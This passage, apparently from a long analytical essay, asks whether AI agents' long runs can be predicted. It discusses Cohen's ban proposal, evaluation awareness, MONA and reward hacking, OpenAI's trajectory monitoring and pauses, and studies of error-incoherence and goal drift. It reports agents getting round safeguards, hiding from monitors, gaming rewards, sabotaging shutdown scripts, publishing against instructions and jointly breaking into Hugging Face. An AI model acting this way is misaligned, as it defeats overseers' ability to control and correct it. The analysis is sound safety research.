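Another reply is that real runs are finite. If an agent can take at most 500 steps, a developer can find out what it will do by running an exact copy to the end. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain that a language model with a cap on its output always stops. Running the model as an agent in an open-ended loop removes this guarantee, and limiting the number of iterations restores it. One could then in principle check the system's behaviour on every possible input, but there are far too many inputs to do this in practice.

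Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, but argues that the check can be impractically slow. He also argues that no general procedure can tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it modifies itself, and that no verifier can at once avoid mistakes, recognise every safe system and run in a practical amount of time. A cautious verifier that approves only the systems it can show to be safe is still possible. It would also reject some safe systems, which would lose some usefulness but cause no harm.

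A more practical weakness of running a copy is that it shows what the original will do only if both receive the same inputs. A developer can copy the charity's booking agent, including the random numbers it uses, but not the hotel staff who will answer its emails or the other customers who want the same rooms. If the copy deals with the real hotel, it makes a second booking instead of predicting the first.

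A simulated environment can also drift from the real one. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown about 244 million times, which turns an atom-sized error into a disk-sized one. Much of an agent's environment is more stable than a pinball's path. For example, a hotel's cancellation policy will probably be the same tomorrow.

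Evaluators can estimate how often an agent does something without copying its environment exactly or predicting every step. If an agent overspends in 30 of 1,000 test bookings, its rate is probably between 2% and 4% on bookings of the same kind. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this estimate, because it covers a limited set of finite runs and allows for error. Yampolskiy cites a related result by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes can be predicted in broad terms even though predicting them in detail requires simulating every step.

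### When the agent learns of the forecast

H fails on program C because C can run H on its own code. Melo and colleagues similarly describe an AI model that contains a safety verifier and runs it on the model's own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model misbehaves on at least one input, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it behaves well.

A less contrary agent can also make a forecast false. Suppose the charity's agent reads in a shared file that a monitor has forecast that it will overspend. It may ask the manager first, which makes the forecast wrong but means it did some good. Or it may switch to a payment method that the monitor doesn't cover.

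Whether a forecast can stay accurate after the agent learns of it depends on how the agent responds. Let p be the announced probability that the agent will overspend, and r(p) the actual probability once the agent has read the announcement. The announcement is accurate if r(p) = p. For example, if r(p) = 0.3 − 0.2p, then announcing 25% is accurate, because 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25. If r changes continuously with p, at least one accurate announcement always exists. But if the agent overspends whenever p is below 50% and never does otherwise, no announcement is accurate, because any p below 50% makes the actual probability 100% and any other p makes it zero.

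The forecaster can avoid this trap by keeping the forecast secret, as long as the agent can't work it out. To work out the forecast, the contrary model has to run the whole verifier inside itself, which it can't do if the verifier needs far more computing power than the model has. A forecaster can also predict what the agent would do if nobody warned or stopped it. Such a forecast can still be true if someone intervenes, but it is hard to check because the run that would have tested it never happens.

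Forecasts of ends can be less likely than forecasts of steps to fail when the agent hears them. Kasparov wants to win, so telling him that he will beat a novice won't make him lose, but telling him that the novice has prepared for his next move may well make him choose another. However, if an agent learns that people expect it to cause harm and plan to stop it, it has a reason to hide what it is doing.

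### The kinds of prediction that survive

The arguments in this section are strongest against predicting every step of a long trajectory by a more capable agent. A forecaster would have to match the agent's decisions and also know how the world will respond to each of them. No guarantee can work for every possible program, but a proof about one deliberately restricted system is possible.

Sampling from a copy of the model makes its next action easier to predict, because the developer doesn't have to be clever enough to think of that action. Developers can also predict how often a behaviour will occur, provided that the test runs resemble real use. Outcomes are predictable when the agent's goal is known and stable and the agent is capable enough to achieve it, but a forecast meant to establish safety must also cover how the agent will achieve it.

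None of the arguments rules out answering narrower questions about a single run, such as whether the booking agent will pay without asking.

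## Views that do not rest safety on prediction

People may not need to forecast an agent's behaviour if they can prevent serious harm by other means. A government could ban the most dangerous agents. A developer could train an agent so that it gains nothing from making its own long-term plans, or let a few people use it under close monitoring and withdraw it if it misbehaves. These measures don't require anyone to foresee the agent's whole trajectory, but they do require other forecasts, such as which agents could escape control and which kinds of damage people could repair.

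### Banning agents that nobody can safely test

In 2024 Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell published "Regulating advanced artificial agents" in *Science*. The paper concerns long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and favour the one they estimate will best serve a given goal over a long period. Its central example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning over a long horizon. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes it more likely to repeat the actions that led to high rewards.

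In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen argued that very advanced agents of this kind would be extremely good at maximising reward. An agent that truly maximises its expected reward, he said, has to remove threats to that reward, including people who might switch the agent off. The argument covers only agents that understand the world at least as well as people do, consider that they might gain by interfering with the source of their reward, and have a workable way of taking control. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless, or even "magnificent", but he thinks nobody knows how to build such an agent on purpose.

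Testing such an agent is either dangerous or uninformative. If evaluators give it a real opportunity to escape control, it may succeed. If they give it a fake one, it may recognise the test, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave well until it is deployed. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating agents, restates this dilemma and compares such behaviour to how people behave in job interviews.

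Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that an agent would escape if it could, and they put it in a simulation. A harmless agent always passes. A harmful one passes only if it recognises the simulation. If it has a 10% chance of doing so, a pass lowers the probability that the agent is harmful from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If it has a 95% chance, a pass lowers the probability only to about 49%. Running more simulations won't help if the agent can recognise them all from the same clues. A good record with weaker agents won't help either, because, as Cohen points out, a trick could work for years and then fail on the first agent able to recognise it.

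The article, as quoted in CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), mainly proposes that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents), and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. In the interview, Cohen described how this could work. Lawmakers would define long-term planning agents in law. Regulators would list dangerous capabilities and estimate how much computing power and what kind of training would produce them. Systems below the threshold would be exempt, and so would systems that purely imitate people, because Cohen expects even a perfect imitator to act no more competently than the people it imitates. Abroad, governments could use export controls and treaties.

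Someone who favours prediction can reply that Cohen's argument for a ban is the same as their own, except that it doesn't assume people can forecast reliably enough. Cohen would relax the ban once someone can verify that an advanced agent would decline a chance to escape, so a good enough method of prediction would also end the ban.

The ban also requires forecasts while it lasts. A regulator has to judge before training whether a system will be able to escape control. This is easier than predicting what the system will choose to do, because the regulator can ignore the system's goals and err on the side of caution, but it is still not easy. When asked for a threshold, Cohen suggested "10 to the 20 something" arithmetic operations, then said it might be 10 to the 30 something. By Cohen's own argument, if regulators set the limit too high, tests may not reveal the mistake. If they set it too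 low, they will ban useful systems, and Cohen admits there will "absolutely" be false positives. *Position* proposes regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, which would avoid guessing at capability, but someone would still have to work out which sequences are dangerous.

### Rewarding only the next step

As an alternative to a ban on long-term planning agents, developers could try to build capable agents that don't plan far ahead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists a short planning horizon among the ways to make an agent less able to form dangerous plans. Cohen has proposed putting an agent in a sealed room with a person and rewarding it only for what happens before the door opens. The agent might understand how its advice would affect the world outside, but it would have no incentive to pursue those effects. This setup would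 be inconvenient for a business that wanted an agent to deal with customers all day.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, that could suit more ordinary work. The Google DeepMind team wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. To count as multi-step, the hack must include at least two steps that are each necessary for the reward but not sufficient alone.

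Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the rewards at successive steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose its first action so as to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An action that earns nothing now can therefore score well because of what it makes possible later. MONA replaces this sum with r₁ + A₁, where A₁ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another model, and must make the judgement without seeing how things turn out. At the second step the agent maximises r₂ + A₂, and so on.

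Suppose the charity's booking agent earns one point if the hotel bill is within the budget recorded in a spreadsheet. During training, it tries raising the budget to £3,200 and books the £3,200 hotel. With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the change to the spreadsheet with the point that follows, so the agent learns to do it again. Under MONA, the later point doesn't count towards the earlier step. An overseer might give 0.5 for looking at hotels outside the city centre. An overseer who sees no reason why changing the budget would help to book a hotel gives that step 0, even without recognising the trick.

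Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three environments. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned less reward and wrote better programs.

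In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning avoided the penalties but learned to hint at nationality in its wording. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its decisions became much worse, while the MONA model's decisions stayed about as good as before.

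The third environment was a small grid on which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in a second box, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers let the MONA agent optimise over more steps, it tended to perform better but was also more likely to cheat. When they made the overseer's judgements less accurate, it had to optimise over more steps to do the task at all.

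These experiments show that the method can work when cheating takes several steps, but they don't show how much it would help on a week-long task. Both language-model environments had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three environments to reward cheating. In the programming environment, they also told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had room to improve its performance.

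Under MONA, an agent can still cheat within a single step or gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. It may also have picked up undesirable habits elsewhere in its training. Farquhar and colleagues present the method as preparation for systems whose strategies people can't follow. They don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

### Work that needs long plans

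One objection to MONA is that some valuable work needs plans that no overseer would think of. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players until they understood it. An overseer scoring that move at the time would probably have marked it down, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such moves difficult or impossible to learn. A company that wants the highest possible profit next year therefore has a reason to train a model directly for that goal.

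Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* gives a partial answer. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI that cares only about their immediate approval could propose one step at a time. If the person can recognise good steps, the AI's best way to win approval is to propose steps that lead to the money. People can often check a plan they could not have produced, so a system with short-term goals can sometimes do long-term work. Carlsmith thinks this applies to much AI safety research, such as finding bugs or running short experiments.

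Carlsmith also lists reasons for doubt. Some tasks may be too hard for people to check, developers may not be able to control what goals a model ends up with, and someone could easily turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one. Rivals who train directly for long-term results may do better. He thinks people may well train long-term systems anyway.

MONA still relies on prediction, because the overseer's approval is a forecast of how useful an action will be. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task after each first step, and used the outcome as the approval instead of a forecast. The cheating came back, because the agent learned to hint at nationality in ways that influenced the copy. MONA therefore only works if the overseer judges whether a step looks like a good idea before seeing the outcome.

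That judgement could be wrong in the case of the school's storage agent, where an overseer might well approve both the deletions and the shorter backup period. MONA would give the agent no incentive to plan the loss of the records, but the two approved steps could still cause it. Overseers using MONA don't have to predict the agent's strategy, but they still have to predict the effects of each step they approve.

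Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely below the size an agent would need to do unacceptable damage. They note that this may strongly constrain agents with far superhuman abilities, though they are unsure how strongly. To choose the step size, a developer must therefore predict how much damage one step could do.

### Limited release, monitoring and rollback

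A company can also accept that it will miss some failures before release, and try to catch them while few people are using the system. OpenAI did this by allowing limited, monitored internal use of a general-purpose model that it had designed to work alone for very long periods, and which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes what happened.

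The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get round it. In one case, it was told to share its results only inside the company, but it published them on a public site, in line with the benchmark's instructions to participants. In another, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem, and continued after a safeguard blocked it. OpenAI concluded that a sequence of actions can lead to an outcome nobody would approve even if each step looks acceptable.

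OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within their instructions for longer. Users got better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

The company also introduced trajectory-level monitoring, which checks the whole course of an agent's work instead of each action alone. The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

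OpenAI tested these changes by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and by the time of the July account it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

This is useful evidence that a company can repair failures it has found, but weaker evidence about failures it has not found. OpenAI gives no catch rate, judged the severity itself, and tested the safeguards on the kind of incident that had led it to build them. The replays were also inexact, because the model might not misbehave the same way again.

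OpenAI concludes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that companies must therefore combine tests before release with monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. The first claim is hard to dispute, because an agent can do so many different things in a long run. But a developer may need to anticipate only the behaviours whose effects it could not undo. Developers can also improve the tests, for instance through deployment simulation, which replays past user conversations with an unreleased model.

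Widening access requires a forecast as well. Suppose 1,000 runs inside the company pass without a serious incident. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of a clean record would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. If it then allows 10,000 more runs, a rate just under that limit would still mean about 30 serious incidents. Even this estimate assumes that the new users give the model the same kind of work. An internal trial by software engineers may be of little use in predicting what happens when schools start using the model.

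The monitor also has to predict where an agent's actions will lead. OpenAI writes that safety over long horizons requires asking "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" A record of past steps is enough to answer this if the agent has already defied an instruction, but not in a case like the school's. Predictive guards try to make this forecast while the agent works.

A rollback also cannot always undo what happened. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its model had published, but other participants had already seen and used the method, and several later record entries cited it. The damage here was slight, and the other participants presumably benefited, but the withdrawal would have been just as incomplete if the model had published a password or somebody's medical records.

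### What OpenAI has done since July

OpenAI has twice paused and resumed training of its most advanced models since then. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability.

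In September a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), Astra had become more persistent, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

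The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A gap in monitoring is worse than an ordinary bug for a strategy that depends on catching failures quickly, because the company may not know when to pause.

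OpenAI has also made it faster to stop a model. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An agent that acts every five seconds could take up to seven more actions before it stopped, on top of whatever it had done before anyone noticed a problem.

The same system requires an approved safety justification for every research task in which a model acts as an agent. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, summarising OpenAI's statement of 18 November, adds that the company now uses safety cases, which require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and slow down its releases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument is partly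 a prediction, because it concerns what the system will do after approval. In July OpenAI stressed how much its tests could miss. It has since asked for more evidence in advance, while keeping its monitors and its ability to pause.

Some of that evidence will come from outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but complains that they won't have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised.

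Releases have continued despite the delays. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, while staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models were harder to control. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a risk assessment before each training run as well as before release. The assessment before training would have to predict the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet.

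### Resilience and the harms people can reverse

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly against relying on foresight. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. Following the scholars Marchant and Stevens, they distinguish four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which come before harm, and liability and resilience, which deal mainly with what happens after it. They think the first two suit AI badly because people struggle to identify its risks before using it.

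One of their examples is a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its makers tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. Another example is an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to talk to it for more than a few turns.

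Resilience means preparing to limit damage whatever its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better technical expertise in government. They want software developers to use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. They also cautiously favour wide access to AI models, although they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Most of these measures would be useful even if their view of AI were wrong.

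They oppose policies that would confine powerful AI to a few developers, which would include much of what Cohen and his co-authors want. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. If everyone relied on a few models, a flaw in one could affect all the products built on it. And a society that trusted a ban would be badly prepared if somebody stole a model or built one in secret. In another essay, which Downes summarises and partly disputes on his blog, Kapoor objects that extraordinary government interventions tend to restrict people because of anticipated harms rather than demonstrated ones.

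Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This criticism applies much less to narrower forecasts, such as how often a booking agent overspends, because a developer can estimate these from test runs.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents to remain manageable mainly because organisations extend trust gradually. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them as quickly as possible would be switched off long before anyone let it run a factory. A supporter of prediction will ask whether good behaviour in small matters tells us anything about behaviour in large ones. An agent that behaves well only while the stakes are low would pass every stage until the last, which is Cohen's testing dilemma again. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering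 problem, and point out that defenders can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and put further protections outside the model. Whether that is enough depends on how well these methods work on much more capable agents, which nobody yet knows. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI would not be continuous with past technologies just because its effects were gradual at first.

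The case for resilience is strongest for harms that people can recover from. A charity can get a refund, and a hospital can stop using a bad program, but that comes too late for patients the program has already harmed. Someone has to predict which harms will be reversible to decide where to rely on recovery and where to insist on prevention, and reversibility can change with time. For about a month after the school's agent shortens the backup period, the bursar can restore the old setting and recover every record. After that, the bursar can still easily change the setting back, but the records will be gone.

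## Does behaviour in short tests show how long runs will go?

Organisations that gradually extend trust to an agent assume that its record on short tasks indicates how it will do on longer ones. Developers who test a model before release rely on the same assumption, because a thousand ten-minute tasks cost far less to run than a thousand week-long ones. The assumption would be wrong if long runs were too irregular to forecast, or if they were regular but went differently from short ones.

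### Consistent and inconsistent failure

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail in the same way each time. They had models attempt each question or task at least 30 times and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the correct one, so it captures mistakes that recur across attempts. Variance measures how much the attempts differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and close to 1 if its mistakes follow almost no pattern.

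In programming tasks, the error depends on unit tests, which are small programs that each check one part of the agent's code. The total error is the share of tests the agent fails. If it passes a particular test in a share q of its attempts, the bias² for that test is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). Suppose three agents attempt a task with two tests:

| Agent | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
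|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A and B fail equally often, but anyone who has watched A can predict which test it will fail next. C is by far the best programmer but has the highest error-incoherence, because its few failures follow no pattern. High error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean that a model is erratic overall.

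### Longer attempts fail less consistently

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included hard science questions, general knowledge, 500 software repairs, and questions about the models' own attitudes to safety. On one question about being disconnected, which the team picked as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

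The team grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning, and in the software repairs it rose with the number of actions. Since models reason for longer about harder questions, the team also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, divided at the median length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but similar average scores, so the difference can't be the effect that gives agent C its high value.

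*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, and that this may be a property of the questions, whichever model answers them. If so, long attempts at these questions would still be harder to forecast, but we would have less reason to expect the same of other tasks. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

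The models are also old, as Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025. They limited each software repair to an hour and 250 messages, far less than the longest runs today. Graham, Barsheshat and others re-examined the paper's data in October 2026, but they looked at the effect of model size and not of length.

Averaging several attempts made o4-mini's answers more consistent, with the variance falling in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent that has sent a hotel a mistaken email can't fix it by averaging, because it would have to undo the first attempt before making another.

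### The dispute about model size

If larger models failed more consistently, the problem might shrink as AI improves, but the results were mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 didn't show the rise on general-knowledge questions. The team also trained small networks to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards a minimum. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which may mean they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

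RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, replies that coherence stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments. He also objects to drawing conclusions about superintelligence from a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1 for incoherence, but it would rarely make a mistake and could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A member of the paper's team, replying on its behalf, accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The paper originally called its measure "incoherence" and now calls it "error-incoherence".

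Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a deeper problem with the version of the measure used for multiple-choice questions. They scored invented sets of answers with the original paper's code. A model that answered correctly eight times out of nine scored 1.000, and one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. The score can therefore rise just because a model gets more questions right. They then applied four more common measures of inconsistency to the original paper's data, such as how often two attempts at a question disagree. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. I think this leaves little support for the idea that larger language models are less consistent, but it doesn't undermine the comparison of longer and shorter attempts with similar scores.

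Graham and colleagues also asked 29 models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 standard OpenAI and Anthropic models gave an average of 1.06 positions per question. A model that other researchers had trained to write insecure code gave the equivalent of about 2.4. Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, but given this inconsistency, experiments on them may reveal little about a system that misbehaves consistently.

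Ambiguous instructions can also make a model's behaviour look inconsistent. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment in which models often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work. Most of this resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority. Clearer instructions might therefore make some long runs easier to forecast.

### Irregular runs and regular rates

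An agent's failures can follow no pattern from run to run and still occur at a steady rate. Such failures are a bigger problem for a monitor that follows a single agent than for a company deciding whether to release one, provided the company has measured the rate on runs as long as those it expects in deployment.

Inconsistent failures also weaken forecasts based on a fixed goal, like Yudkowsky's about the drive to the airport. If an agent goes wrong in a different way each time, no single aim explains its failures. Its successes, and any harm it causes while succeeding, may still be predictable. RobertM points out that the Hot Mess study almost rules out, by assumption, models that deceive their testers. Such a model could behave well in every test and then consistently misbehave afterwards.

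### How rankings change with task length

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) compared the same models on short and long tasks in *Beyond pass@1*. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses. In the simpler harness, their average success rate was 76.3% on the shortest tasks, 59.8% and 50.5% on the next two groups, and 52.1% on the longest.

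GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on the shortest tasks, with 94.9%, but fourth on the longest, with 66.7%. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on the shortest tasks (75.8% and 74.7%), but on the longest, Qwen3 30B scored 34.3% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.5%.

The overall order was more stable than these cases suggest. The same four models led on both short and long tasks, and the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. GLM-4.5 Air's first place on short tasks meant little, because only two percentage points separated the top four and the margin of error was four or five points. Short tasks were a good guide to which models were strong, but a poor guide to how much each would decline. For example, DeepSeek V3 started two points behind GLM-4.5 Air and finished 13 points ahead.

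Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster with task length than a developer would calculate by treating errors at each step as independent. In one comparison, they assume that tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours have about four times as many steps as the shortest ones. If errors were independent, the success rate on the longer tasks would be the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B this gives 33%, but its actual success rate was 22%.

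Their own figures contradict this for most of the models. At this length, eight of the ten did better than the formula predicts. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, succeeded 63% of the time, while the formula predicted 30%. The formula was therefore too pessimistic for most models and dangerously optimistic for a few. Chen and colleagues list it as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

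How much scores fell on longer tasks depended heavily on the type of work. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly finished tasks, the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Forecasts based on human working time can therefore be wrong even if the agent's error rate per action never changes.

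Some failures rarely appeared in short tasks. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its shortest runs before completing the first part of the task, but 25% of its longest. For DeepSeek V3, the share of runs in which its choice of tools suddenly became disorderly rose from 4% to 19%. Khanal and colleagues call these episodes meltdowns and suggest that capable models attempt more ambitious plans, which sometimes go wrong. But they detect meltdowns by the variety of tools an agent uses over a few actions, so they may also be counting ordinary exploration.

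The second harness let the models keep notes but didn't improve any model's score on the two longer groups of tasks. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. A forecast based on one harness may therefore fail when a customer runs the same model in another.

Some tasks stay easier than others when a model repeats them, which helps a forecaster. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on which GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt and 25% of the time on all eight attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 61% chance of success, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time.

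### Goal drift

An agent can also finish its task while pursuing something other than the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call a gradual departure from an assigned goal "goal drift" in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave agents a goal in their instructions, then either exposed the agents to competing goals or had them pursue another goal for a while as a means to the assigned one. They compared the agents' later choices and the resulting profits with a neutral baseline.

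For instance, the charity's agent might spend a morning collecting loyalty points to reduce the hotel bill. It has drifted if it keeps choosing hotels for their points after the discount has run out.

All the agents drifted more from their goal when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure to abandon it, though some models kept to it much better than others. Further experiments gave evidence that agents become more prone to repeat patterns in the text as the record of their work grows. This would explain why good behaviour in the first hour is weak evidence about behaviour in the tenth. By then the record contains hours of the agent's own actions, which may influence it more than a few lines of instructions at the start. In a related problem, OpenAI's long-running model tended to lose track of its instructions during long runs.

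*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the same code, argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals. It also cites Vending-Bench, a simulation of managing a vending machine in which even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Arike's team applied pressure on purpose, so its results show that drift can happen and how it might work, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

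### Good behaviour on short tasks only

Some people argue that alignment could hold on short tasks and fail on long ones. A model that can write only a paragraph never has to decide how a character should develop over a novel, so nobody can tell whether its training gave it the preferences its developers wanted. A few minutes of work can show that a model is polite and refuses dangerous requests, but not how it would run a research programme for a month, weighing its employer's money against the interests of patients. The model may describe a sensible plan if asked, but until it carries out its own plans, the description is weak evidence of what it would do.

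On this view, success at aligning today's models is little evidence about much more capable ones, and it could give developers false confidence. But a long task consists largely of short ones, and an agent that always asks before spending money in ten-minute tasks may well do the same three weeks into a long one. Task lengths have also grown step by step, so developers can observe agents at each length before they reach the next, although the steps now come only months apart. Developers could let agents do long tasks in relatively safe fields first, but commercial pressure may push them to start with AI research, where a mistake could affect later models.

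Tests of single steps don't show whether taking one harmful step makes a model more likely to take the next. Suppose a harmful plan has 100 steps, and a model tested on any one of them alone would take it 1% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that the model carries out the whole plan is 0.01^100, which is effectively zero. But an agent reads the record of its own actions, and if taking the first step makes it willing to take all the others, the chance is about 1%. Inconsistency can therefore protect people against long harmful plans, as long as the model stays inconsistent once the plan is under way.

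### Many agents at once

In July 2026, many of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face communicated and carried out the attack together, although they were supposed to work in isolation. None of the experiments discussed here could have shown this behaviour, because they all tested agents separately. Khanal and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't cover coordination between agents.

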